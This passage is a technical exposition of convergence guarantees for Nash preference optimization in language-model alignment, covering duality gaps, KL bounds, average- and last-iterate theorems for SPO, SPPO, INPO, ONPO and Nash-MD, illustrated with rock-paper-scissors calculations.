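# Convergence guarantees for Nash preference optimization and the assumptions behind them

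## The preference game and how distance from its equilibrium is measured

Developers usually finish training a large language model with feedback about which of two responses to a prompt people prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to score highly. Instead of training a reward model, Nash preference optimization, also called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), treats the comparisons as payoffs in a game between two language models. It looks for an equilibrium of that game, which is a way of responding that no other beats more than half the time.

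Many papers in this area prove that their algorithm converges to the equilibrium. How much such a proof guarantees for an actual model depends on details that are not specified by the word "converges". Those details are hard to discuss without exact definitions of the game and its distance measures.

### From comparisons to a game

Let x be a prompt, and y and y′ two responses to it. The preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The theory assumes little about P beyond P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1, which implies P(y ≻ y | x) = 1/2. A policy π, such as a language model, assigns every prompt a probability distribution over responses. Averaging P over prompts and over the two policies' responses gives P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of π against π′.

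Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this into a game for language models. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′). The other picks π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always sum to 1, and the two players have the same options, so the game is constant-sum and symmetric. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

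When both players use the Nash policy, neither can gain by switching alone. Averaged over prompts, this policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

If preferences came from a single reward, the game would be unnecessary. The usual reward model, due to Bradley and Terry, sets P(y ≻ y′ | x) to a logistic function of the difference between the two responses' scores, so the response with the highest score beats all others and the Nash policy plays it. But a population's preferences can be cyclic even if every individual's are consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works through the classic example. One type of annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If each type makes up a third of the population, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to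 C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The same cycle appears whenever each type makes up less than half the population. No response is then a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other response head to head.

Rock-paper-scissors is the cleanest version of the circle and will serve as the standing example. There is one prompt and there are three responses, and every win probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. Subtracting 1/2 leaves the row response's margin over the column response:

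| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Paper | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |

### Why a Nash policy exists even in a cycle

The existence argument predates its use on language models. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studied learners that repeatedly pick two actions and observe only which one won, as when a search engine interleaves two rankings and records the clicks. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, although problems without one arise regularly in practice. Dudík and colleagues instead proposed finding a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over actions that has at least an even chance against each action.

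When the set of responses is finite and players can randomize, a von Neumann winner always exists. Call the matrix of margins A. Swapping the two players flips the sign of every entry, so A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A). By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the column player can limit it. Call this value v. The players have identical options and opposite payoffs, so swapping them turns v into −v but leaves the game unchanged. Hence v = 0. The row player therefore has a distribution over responses with an expected margin of at least zero against every response. This distribution is a von Neumann winner, and the proof does not assume that preferences are transitive.

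Suppose a policy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Against it, rock has a margin of (s − p)/2, paper (r − s)/2 and scissors (p − r)/2. At equilibrium none of these margins is positive, so s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ s, and each probability is one third.

Dudík and colleagues also explain why they did not use two simpler alternatives, the Borda winner and the Copeland winner. The Borda winner is the action that does best against a uniformly random action, and the Copeland winner is the one that wins the most pairings. Adding identical copies of an action can change either of these, but it does not affect a von Neumann winner. This robustness seems particularly valuable for text, where any good answer has many near-copies. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the unique von Neumann winner.

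The 2015 von Neumann winner differs from the Nash policy of Munos and colleagues in one way. With context, it is a probability distribution over deterministic policies from a fixed class. A language model already randomizes its response to each prompt, so a single model can in principle represent the whole distribution.

Munos and colleagues think the mixture is desirable, and give the example of a population of three types with conflicting tastes over three responses. When one type is slightly rarer than the other two, the reward-maximizing policy always plays a single response. If that type becomes slightly more common than the others, the policy switches completely to another response. The Nash policy plays each response about a third of the time in both cases, and shifts only by about as much as the population does. Pásztor and colleagues object that such randomness is a drawback wherever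 users need consistent answers, and that the Nash policy cannot avoid it when no response has majority support. Both points seem right. They don't affect the mathematics of convergence, but the value of a theorem about reaching the Nash policy depends on how desirable that policy is.

### The regularized game

Most algorithms in this literature solve a modified game. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and each player pays a penalty for moving away from it:

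V_β(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm) and averaged over prompts. The number β > 0, written τ in some papers, sets the strength of the penalty. The original game is the version without the penalty. Munos and colleagues motivate the penalty by noting that a learned preference model is more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and that developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe.

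Without the penalty, the game may have many Nash policies. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth response that was an exact copy of rock, every way of splitting rock's one-third probability between the two copies would be an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues proved that the regularized game has exactly one Nash policy.

That policy satisfies an equation which recurs in nearly every proof. Hold the opponent π′ fixed. The best response then reweights the reference policy by the exponential of each response's win rate, just as the optimal RLHF policy reweights it by the exponential of reward. An equilibrium policy is a best response to itself, so

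π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

where P(y ≻ π*) is the win rate of the single response y against π*. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe this as the fixed point that every NLHF algorithm is chasing. That is a little too broad, since several self-play methods aim at the original game.

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the equation implies that the odds between two responses can differ from their odds under the reference policy by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability, which is why Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, restrict the game to policies that can produce the same responses as the reference policy.

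In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, playing each move one third of the time solves the equation for every β, so the penalty changes nothing. Suppose instead that π_ref plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, with β = 0.1. The solution is then roughly 36.0% rock, 38.4% paper and 25.6% scissors. Paper gains the most because the reference policy pulls both players towards rock. This policy is not an equilibrium of the original game, since always playing paper beats it about 55% of the time. This is an instance of what Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call the unavoidable bias of regularization.

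### The duality gap

The standard measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap. For the original game,

gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π″ of P(π ≻ π″)

The first term is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against π, and the second is the lowest win rate π can suffer. These are the same event seen from two sides. Because P(π ≻ π″) = 1 − P(π″ ≻ π), the second term equals 1 minus the first, and the gap simplifies to

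gap(π) = 2·(best opponent's win rate − 1/2)

A duality gap of 0.1 means that some opponent wins 55% of the time. For example, the policy that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each has this gap, because always playing paper wins against it with probability 0.4 + 0.3/2 = 0.55, counting a tie as half a win. The gap is twice the opponent's margin above 1/2, and this factor of two is easy to miss when reading theorems. Dudík and colleagues define an ε-approximate von Neumann winner as a policy that beats every policy with probability at least 1/2 − ε/2, which is equivalent to a duality gap of at most ε.

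In the regularized game the definition is the same with V_β in place of P, and so is the algebra: the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's payoff exceeds 1/2. But the payoff now includes both players' penalties, so a regularized gap of 0.1 no longer translates into a 55% win rate. For a single prompt the maximum has a closed form, and the gap equals

2·[β·log Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − 1/2]

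With the lopsided reference policy above and β = 0.1, four policies come out as follows:

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Best opponent's win rate | Gap, original game | Gap, regularized game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3 each) | 50% | 0 | 0.029 |
| Regularized Nash policy (0.360, 0.384, 0.256) | 55.2% | 0.104 | 0 |
| Reference policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 70% | 0.4 | 0.149 |
| Always rock | 100% | 1 | 0.784 |

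No policy beats the uniform policy in the original game, but the reference policy has a slight advantage over it in the regularized game, because the two tie in the comparisons and only the uniform policy incurs a penalty. A bound on the gap in one game is therefore not a bound on the gap in the other.

The maximum runs over all possible opponents, and for language models nobody can search the space of all texts for the best one. Testing a model against a handful of rivals therefore gives only a lower limit on its gap. If one rival wins 55% of the time, for example, the gap is at least 0.1. The gap is also an average over prompts, and the best opponent can choose a separate reply to each one. A gap of 0.1 could therefore describe a model that is slightly exploitable on every prompt, or one that plays always-rock on one prompt in ten and plays perfectly on the rest. Horwitz and colleagues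 object to this kind of averaging in NLHF generally, and replace the expected payoff with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes.

### What a bound on KL divergence adds

Many theorems bound KL(π* ‖ π) instead of the gap, where π* is the regularized Nash policy and π is the policy that training produced. The gap measures how much an opponent can exploit π, while the KL divergence measures how far π is from π*. Measuring distance to π* makes sense because the regularized game has only one Nash policy.

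The KL divergence also limits differences in win rate. If two policies have a KL divergence of k nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total difference in their probabilities (the L1 distance) to √(2k), so their win rates against any given opponent differ by at most √(k/2). A divergence of 0.005 nats from π* thus keeps every win rate within five percentage points of what π* would get, and adds at most 0.1 to the duality gap of π* in the original game. At 2 nats the permitted difference reaches 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules anything out. A theorem's KL bound can therefore shrink quickly and still guarantee nothing about win rates, because it may remain far above 2 nats after as many updates as a developer can run.

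The KL divergence and the regularized gap are loosely linked. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) show that a policy π playing the regularized game against π* receives exactly 1/2 − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Any policy other than π* therefore receives strictly less than 1/2, which proves that π* is unique. In the same game, π* receives 1/2 + β·KL(π ‖ π*), so the regularized gap is at least 2β·KL(π ‖ π*). With β = 0.01, a regularized gap of 0.1 still allows a divergence of up to 5 nats, and such a policy might behave very differently from π*.

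The reverse bound, on the regularized gap in terms of KL divergence, is weaker. Zhou and colleagues bound the gap by (2|Y|²/β)·KL(π* ‖ π) + 2β·KL(π ‖ π*), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. In rock-paper-scissors |Y|² is 9, but for paragraphs of text it is so large that the bound is useless unless KL(π* ‖ π) is correspondingly tiny.

### Five questions to ask of a convergence theorem

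Theorems that look alike in their abstracts can differ on any of the following points.

1. Which policy does the theorem describe? Some results concern the average iterate, the uniform mixture of all policies produced during training, and others the last iterate, the policy held when training stops. A learner can circle through rock, paper and scissors forever while its average settles at one third each, and Zhou and colleagues point out that storing and running every past version of a language model is impractical.

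2. Which game does it concern? Convergence in the regularized game leads to a policy that depends on β and on the reference policy, and that policy may lose to some opponent once the penalties are gone.

3. Does it assume exact win rates? Many proofs use an exact oracle, which supplies each response's true win rate against the current policy without error. Real training has individual votes, from people or from a judge (a model that stands in for them), and Zhang and colleagues concede that the exact quantities are difficult to obtain in practice.

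4. Is the policy tabular? A tabular policy has a separate free parameter for every prompt and response, so an update can set each probability independently, apart from the requirement that they sum to 1. In a neural network the same parameters serve all prompts, and a few gradient steps only approximate the update that the proof analyses.

5. What coverage does it need? Coverage is how well the collected comparisons include the responses and opponents that the guarantee refers to. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, note that most analyses take the game as fixed and known, whereas in training each update determines which responses the model samples, and so which parts of the game the data can reveal.

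## Theorems about the average of all training policies

The oldest convergence results for preference games concern the average iterate. They come from online learning, which studies learners who must choose before they see how well each option would have done. The main proof is short enough to give in full, and one line of it also shows why the last policy can drift away from equilibrium while the average approaches it.

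### From low regret to a small duality gap

In self-play, the policy π_t of round t competes against a copy of itself. With an exact oracle, the learner then sees r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t), the win rate of every response against the current policy. The policy's own win rate is 1/2 in every round, because both sides use the same policy. Regret is the amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten that record over T rounds:

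Reg(T) = max over π of [P(π ≻ π_1) + … + P(π ≻ π_T)] − T/2

For example, if Reg(100) = 5, some fixed policy would have won 55% of the time against those 100 policies. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T tends to zero for any sequence of win rates.

Let π̄ be the average iterate. Anyone who plays against π̄ meets one of the T policies at random, so

P(π ≻ π̄) = [P(π ≻ π_1) + … + P(π ≻ π_T)]/T

Subtract 1/2 from both sides and choose the best π. The left side becomes the best opponent's margin over π̄, and the right side becomes Reg(T)/T. The duality gap is twice that margin, so

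gap(π̄) = 2·Reg(T)/T

In the original game, then, the average regret and the average iterate's gap are the same quantity up to a factor of two.

The idea goes back to Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), though papers on language models usually cite the later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). In the 1996 paper, the learner faces an opponent who picks the most damaging reply in every round. With n options, the learner's average strategy after T rounds comes within √(2·log n/T) + log n/T of the best possible guarantee. This error vanishes as T grows, so the argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem.

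What remains is to find an algorithm with low regret. The standard one is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which is mirror descent with a KL penalty:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(η·r_t(y))/Z_t

Here η is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. To bound the regret against a fixed policy π, follow its KL divergence from the current policy. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π gives

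KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = η·P(π ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

Z_t is the average of exp(η·r_t(y)) over responses drawn from π_t. The win rates r_t(y) lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 under π_t, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Therefore

η·(P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) + η²/8

Now sum over all T rounds. The KL terms cancel in pairs except for the first and last, and what survives is at most D, the largest possible value of KL(π ‖ π_1). This yields Reg(T) ≤ D/η + ηT/8. A large step size inflates the second term and a small one the first. The best compromise is η = √(8D/T), which gives

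gap(π̄) ≤ √(2D/T)

D equals −log of the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any response. If the starting policy is uniform, D is log |Y|. In rock-paper-scissors this is about 1.1, so the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 220 updates. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates.

### SPO, SPPO and INPO

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, brought this reduction to preference-based training with an algorithm called SPO. The usual recipe trains two no-regret learners against each other. Swamy and colleagues showed that one is enough. If two copies of a deterministic learner start from the same policy, the symmetry of the game gives them identical feedback in the first round, hence identical policies in the second, and so on. Their main theorem accordingly states that the average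 iterate is within 2·Reg(T)/T of equilibrium for any no-regret algorithm. (Their payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles every margin relative to win rates.)

They also derived a rate faster than 1/√T for an easy case. Suppose one policy beats every other by more than Δ, and no other pair differs by more than Δ. The error of the average then falls like |Π|/(ΔT), up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies. But this bound grows with |Π| itself rather than its logarithm, which makes it hard to use when the options are whole texts.

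*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which applies multiplicative weights to a language model by regression. In each round, the network learns to match log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) to its value under the exact multiplicative weights update. The theorem assumes that the regression is realizable, meaning that some available policy fits these values perfectly, and that training finds that policy. Under these assumptions, SPPO is equivalent to multiplicative weights, and the gap of the average policy after T rounds is of order 1/√T.

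The hidden factor depends on D, which Wu and colleagues describe as a "(large) constant". Their proof uses a step size of D/√T, which makes the bound grow in proportion to D. A step size of 2√(D/T) in the same inequality avoids this linear dependence and gives a gap of at most 2√(D/T). More seriously, the algorithm they ran differs from the one in the theorem because it replaces log Z_t with η/2 instead of computing it. By the inequality above, the error is at most η²/8, which is very small for the step sizes the theorem requires. But their experiments used η of about 1,000, and they calculate that at that size log Z_t is close to η, rather than η/2, when preferences follow a strict ranking.

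INPO, the algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, targets the regularized game. Each update also pulls the policy towards π_ref, and regret now includes the KL penalties. The proof needs one more step, because a penalty is not linear in the policy the way a win rate is. KL divergence is convex, however, so the mixture's penalty is at most the average of the individual penalties. Mixing can therefore only help, and the equality between gap and regret becomes an upper bound. In the notation used here, their Theorem 3 reads

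regularized gap(π̄) ≤ O(max(Bβ, 1)·√(D/T))

where B is an assumed limit on |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| for the policies that appear in training.

The assumption about B looks restrictive, but exact updates satisfy it automatically. Each update shrinks the existing shift in log-odds from π_ref by a factor of 1 − ηβ and then adds at most η. If the step size is at most 1/β, the shift can therefore never exceed 1/β, so Bβ ≤ 1 and the factor disappears. D becomes harmless for a similar reason. The proof only has to consider the best opponent of π̄, and in the regularized game that opponent's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 1/β. The bound is then of order 1/√(βT), however many responses exist. This is a real advantage over the original game, where D can be enormous. It comes at the cost of measuring the gap with penalties included, and none of it carries over to a neural network whose updates are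 inexact. (INPO itself outputs the last policy, for which the same paper has a separate theorem.)

### How a prediction step improves the rate

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) return to the original game in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. They bound the gap for ordinary mirror descent by 4√(D/T), the same rate as above with a larger constant. Their own algorithm, ONPO, achieves a gap of order 1/T.

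Regret arises because the learner has to choose π_t before seeing r_t. ONPO guesses that r_t will resemble r_{t−1}, and updates on the guess before the round starts. Once the real win rates arrive, it redoes the update with them. The two steps combine into a single formula, which Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, writes in terms of losses. With win rates it becomes

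π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·(2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)))

The exponent is the latest win rate plus its most recent change, so a response whose win rate has just fallen gets a smaller exponent than its latest win rate alone would give.

For this kind of update, earlier work on online learning supplies the regret bound

Reg(T) ≤ D/η + η·Σ(largest change in any win rate)² − (1/4η)·Σ(L1 change in the policy)²

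where both changes run from one round to the next. In general the middle term could grow with T. In self-play it cannot outgrow the last term, since win rates against the current policy change only when that policy changes. If π_t differs from π_{t−1} by δ in L1 distance, no response's win rate moves by more than δ. With η ≤ 1/2, the negative term cancels the positive one in every round after the first. The regret then stays below D/η + η however long training continues, and dividing by T gives the 1/T rate.

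The constant in the published theorem is too small, though. It sets η to the smaller of 1/2 and √D and states a gap of at most 4√D/T. That follows from the proof only if η = √D, which requires D ≤ 1/4. But D is at least log |Y|, and so at least 0.69 as soon as there are two responses. The step size is therefore always 1/2, and the proof actually gives

gap(π̄) ≤ (4D + 1)/T

The corrected ONPO bound still decreases as 1/T. In rock-paper-scissors it falls to 0.1 after 54 updates, compared with 220 for ordinary multiplicative weights. The correction matters more when D is large, because the corrected bound grows with D and the ordinary bound with √D. The corrected bound becomes smaller than the ordinary one only after roughly 8D + 4 updates. Both are upper limits, so ONPO may well outperform multiplicative weights before then, but the theorem doesn't show it.

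This result is much easier to prove than its counterpart for general games because the preference game is symmetric. Ha proved only in September 2026 that the same update keeps each player's regret below a constant that does not depend on T, in games with any number of players and arbitrary payoffs. The proof gives no explicit value for the constant.

### Why the last policy can move away

None of these bounds applies to the last policy, π_T. When multiplicative weights is run on the original game, the last policy never makes progress in a large class of games.

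Take a game with a Nash policy π* that gives every response positive probability, such as rock-paper-scissors. No response beats π* more than half the time, and the responses' win rates against it, weighted by π*, average exactly 1/2. Every response must therefore tie with π*, and so must every policy: P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2. Put π = π* into the KL equation from the regret proof:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η/2 ≥ 0

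The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because Z_t is the average of exp(η·r_t(y)) under π_t, and the logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average exponent, which is η/2. Equality holds only if every response π_t can produce has the same win rate against π_t. If π_t still gives every response positive probability, this happens only when π_t is a Nash policy. A smaller step size slows the outward drift but cannot reverse it.

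Here is one update with η = 1, starting from a policy that plays too much rock:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL from uniform policy | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Win rate against this policy | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.375 | | |
| After | 0.498 | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.061 | 0.28 |

The update correctly raises the probability of paper, which beats the current policy. But it also lowers the probability of scissors, although equilibrium requires more scissors, and it hardly changes the probability of rock, which breaks even. Later, when paper has become too common, scissors starts to gain, and then rock again. The policy spirals outwards. Close to the centre, one turn takes about 22 updates at this step size, and the KL divergence grows by about 8% per update.

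Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this movement away from equilibrium for zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every option. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* shows that with any constant step size, play converges to the boundary, where some option has probability zero. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy on the boundary has a gap of at least 1/3, which is worse than the starting policy in the table. With infinitely small steps, the drift disappears but play still does not converge. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) shows that in this limit almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, and that changing the regularizer does not stop the cycling.

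The average can converge all the same, and multiplying all the updates together shows how. After T updates, the odds of the last policy between two responses y and y′ are the starting odds times

exp(ηT·[P(y ≻ π̄) − P(y′ ≻ π̄)])

Suppose training starts with rock and paper equally likely, and after 1,000 updates with η = 0.1 the last policy plays paper 20 times as often as rock. Paper's win rate against the average policy is then higher than rock's by only log(20)/100, or three percentage points, so the average can be almost perfect even when the last policy is very lopsided.

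Swamy and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. They defined preferences by where the robot ended up on a plane, so that each position lost to those in the eighth of a circle just ahead of it. During training, the robot kept sweeping out full circles. Averaged over training, its positions covered all directions, as the equilibrium requires, but the policy at any given moment favoured one direction and so lost to a policy favouring the next. Despite this, the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data, rather than the mixture that the theoretical version returns.

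### What it takes to deploy the average

To use the average iterate, a developer has to keep every model from π_1 to π_T. For each response, the developer picks one of them uniformly at random, and that model generates the whole response. Generation takes no more compute than usual, since only one model runs at a time. Zhou and colleagues' objection about storage is more serious. A model with 8 billion parameters occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 220 models of that size, the number in the rock-paper-scissors bound, would need about 3.5 terabytes.

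The objection is much weaker when training has few rounds. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that training typically uses about three iterations and that the mixture "can be directly deployed". They nevertheless output the last policy, citing common practice and a separate claim about its convergence. This gives up a guarantee they could have kept by storing three models, although the guarantee is weak after so few updates.

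The model has to be drawn once per response, not once per word. If one model always writes "red wine" and another always writes "cold beer", drawing a model with equal probability for each word produces "red beer" a quarter of the time, which neither model would ever write. Swamy and colleagues avoid the draw by assuming a convex policy class, which contains every mixture of its members, so a single policy can replace the whole collection. Tabular policies form such a class, but networks of a fixed architecture generally do not. A developer could train a new network to imitate samples from the mixture, and the guarantee would then hold up to the imitation error.

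Averaging the networks' weights is much cheaper, since it leaves a single model. It is also a different operation, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. The difference appears even in the smallest possible network, which has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then normalize). Take two such policies for rock-paper-scissors, one playing (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) and the other (0.64, 0.18, 0.18):

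| Way of combining the two | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one policy at random | 0.330 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.005 |
| Average the scores | 0.160 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.26 |

The mixture is almost exactly the Nash policy, but always playing scissors beats the score-averaged policy 63% of the time. In deeper networks, averaging can produce a bad policy even when both networks represent the same policy. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the swapped network with the original blends the two units into one.

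Weight averaging comes closer to a true mixture when the networks are close together, as successive checkpoints of one run often are. Munos and colleagues rely on this in Nash-EMA, an algorithm that trains against an opponent whose weights are a moving average of past weights. They describe that opponent as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies. The approximation is good when the weights have moved little, which is also when averaging changes the policy least. The regret proof does not extend to this opponent, because the step from regret to gap requires P(π ≻ π̄) to be the exact average of the win rates against the individual policies, which does not hold for a network with averaged weights.

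## Theorems about the last policy in the regularized game

In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, multiplicative weights moves the last policy away from equilibrium. Adding the KL penalty reverses this if the step size is small enough, and several papers use this to prove that the last policy converges to the regularized Nash policy π*. Their theorems all assume a tabular policy, and all except EGPO's also assume an exact oracle.

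### Why the penalty turns cycling into contraction

On the regularized game, mirror descent makes the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t))

The first two factors move the policy a fraction ηβ of the way back to the reference policy, measured in log-probabilities. The third raises the responses that beat the current policy. The regularized Nash policy π* is a fixed point of this update, so subtracting the logarithm of π* from both sides shows what happens to the error:

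log(π_{t+1}(y)/π*(y)) = (1−ηβ)·log(π_t(y)/π*(y)) + η·[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π*)] + constant

The first term on the right is the old error, shrunk by the penalty. The bracket is the effect of the game, which causes the cycling. To check whether it pushes the policy outwards, weight it by how much π_t overplays or underplays each response:

Σ_y (π_t(y) − π*(y))·[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π*)] = 1/2 − P(π_t ≻ π*) − P(π* ≻ π_t) + 1/2 = 0

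With infinitely small steps, the game therefore moves the policy neither towards π* nor away from it. Only the penalty changes the distance, and KL(π* ‖ π) falls at a rate of β·[KL(π* ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*)], so it decays at least exponentially. A finite step overshoots, just as a step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle. The overshoot is of order η² and the penalty's pull towards π* is of order ηβ, so the pull is larger when η is small compared with β.

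The rock-paper-scissors policy (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) used earlier has a KL divergence of 0.057 from the uniform policy. With η = 1, one update without a penalty raises this to 0.061, while one with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.050. Near the uniform policy, each regularized update multiplies the divergence by about (1−ηβ)² + η²/12. At η = 1, the divergence therefore falls by 11% per update for β = 0.1 but rises by 6% for β = 0.01. With β = 0.01, the policy spirals inwards only if η is below about 0.24.

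### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues keep this update but change the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities. If the current policy plays one of two responses 90% of the time and the reference policy plays it 50% of the time, their odds are 9 and 1. An equal geometric mixture has odds of 3 and plays the response 75% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary mixture. Nash-MD then takes a mirror descent step from m_t, with m_t as the opponent too:

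π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η·P(y ≻ m_t))

Munos and colleagues prove that every such update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The proof has three steps. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ m_t) − η·P(π* ≻ m_t) + log Z_t

where Z_t is the normalizing factor. Because m_t mixes log-probabilities, its divergence from π* splits into parts:

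KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ηβ·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − ηβ·KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)

This gives the contraction factor 1−ηβ. Hoeffding's lemma bounds log Z_t by η/2 + η²/8, since m_t wins half the time against itself. The sum then consists of the contraction, the η² term and η·[1/2 − V_β(π*, m_t)]. The last term is never positive, because π* has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent in the regularized game. The opponent is the mixture m_t because the payoff V_β(π*, m_t) contains the penalty of m_t, and the mixture supplies exactly that term.

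The published proof has 2η² instead of η²/8 because it uses a more general lemma in place of Hoeffding's. The constant is 16 times larger, which matters when each update takes a lot of compute.

With a fixed step size, repeating the inequality gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1−ηβ)^T·KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 2η/β

so the guarantee stops improving at 2η/β. This is partly a real limit and not just slack in the proof. When Nash-MD comes to rest, its policy is the best response to the mixture m, not to itself, and so it generally differs from π*. Take the lopsided reference policy from before (60% rock, 20% paper, 20% scissors), with β = 0.1 and η = 1. Nash-MD comes to rest at about 34.1% rock, 40.9% paper and 25.0% scissors, while π* is 36.0%, 38.4% and 25.6%. The divergence between them is only about 0.0014 nats, though, far less than the 20 nats that the inequality allows.

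To remove the floor, Munos and colleagues let the steps shrink as η_t = 2/(β(t+2)). An induction on the one-step inequality then gives their main theorem:

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1))

The first step in this schedule has ηβ = 1, which makes the mixture equal to the reference policy. π_1 is therefore the best response to π_ref regardless of the initial policy. Later steps are smaller and keep more of the current policy.

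The 1/T rate has a large constant. Since π* has a payoff of at least 1/2 against π_ref, and no win rate exceeds 1, the divergence before any training, KL(π* ‖ π_ref), is at most 1/(2β). The theorem's bound drops below 1/(2β) only once T + 1 exceeds 16/β, which is 160 for β = 0.1. With the constant from Hoeffding's lemma, the bound becomes 1/(2β²(T+1)), and 10 updates are enough to match 1/(2β) for β = 0.1.

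For language models, the mixture is hard to compute because it needs a normalizing factor over all possible texts. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' scores for each next token. The resulting policy differs from m_t, and they leave studying the difference to future work.

### Playing against the current policy: INPO and MTPO

INPO avoids the mixture as an opponent and uses the update at the start of this section, with π_t playing against itself. Theorem 4 of the INPO paper covers its last policy. In the convention used here, where η is the step size and not its inverse, Zhang and colleagues prove

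KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 8C²η², with C = max(Bβ, 1)

and, with the same shrinking steps as Nash-MD,

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T+1))

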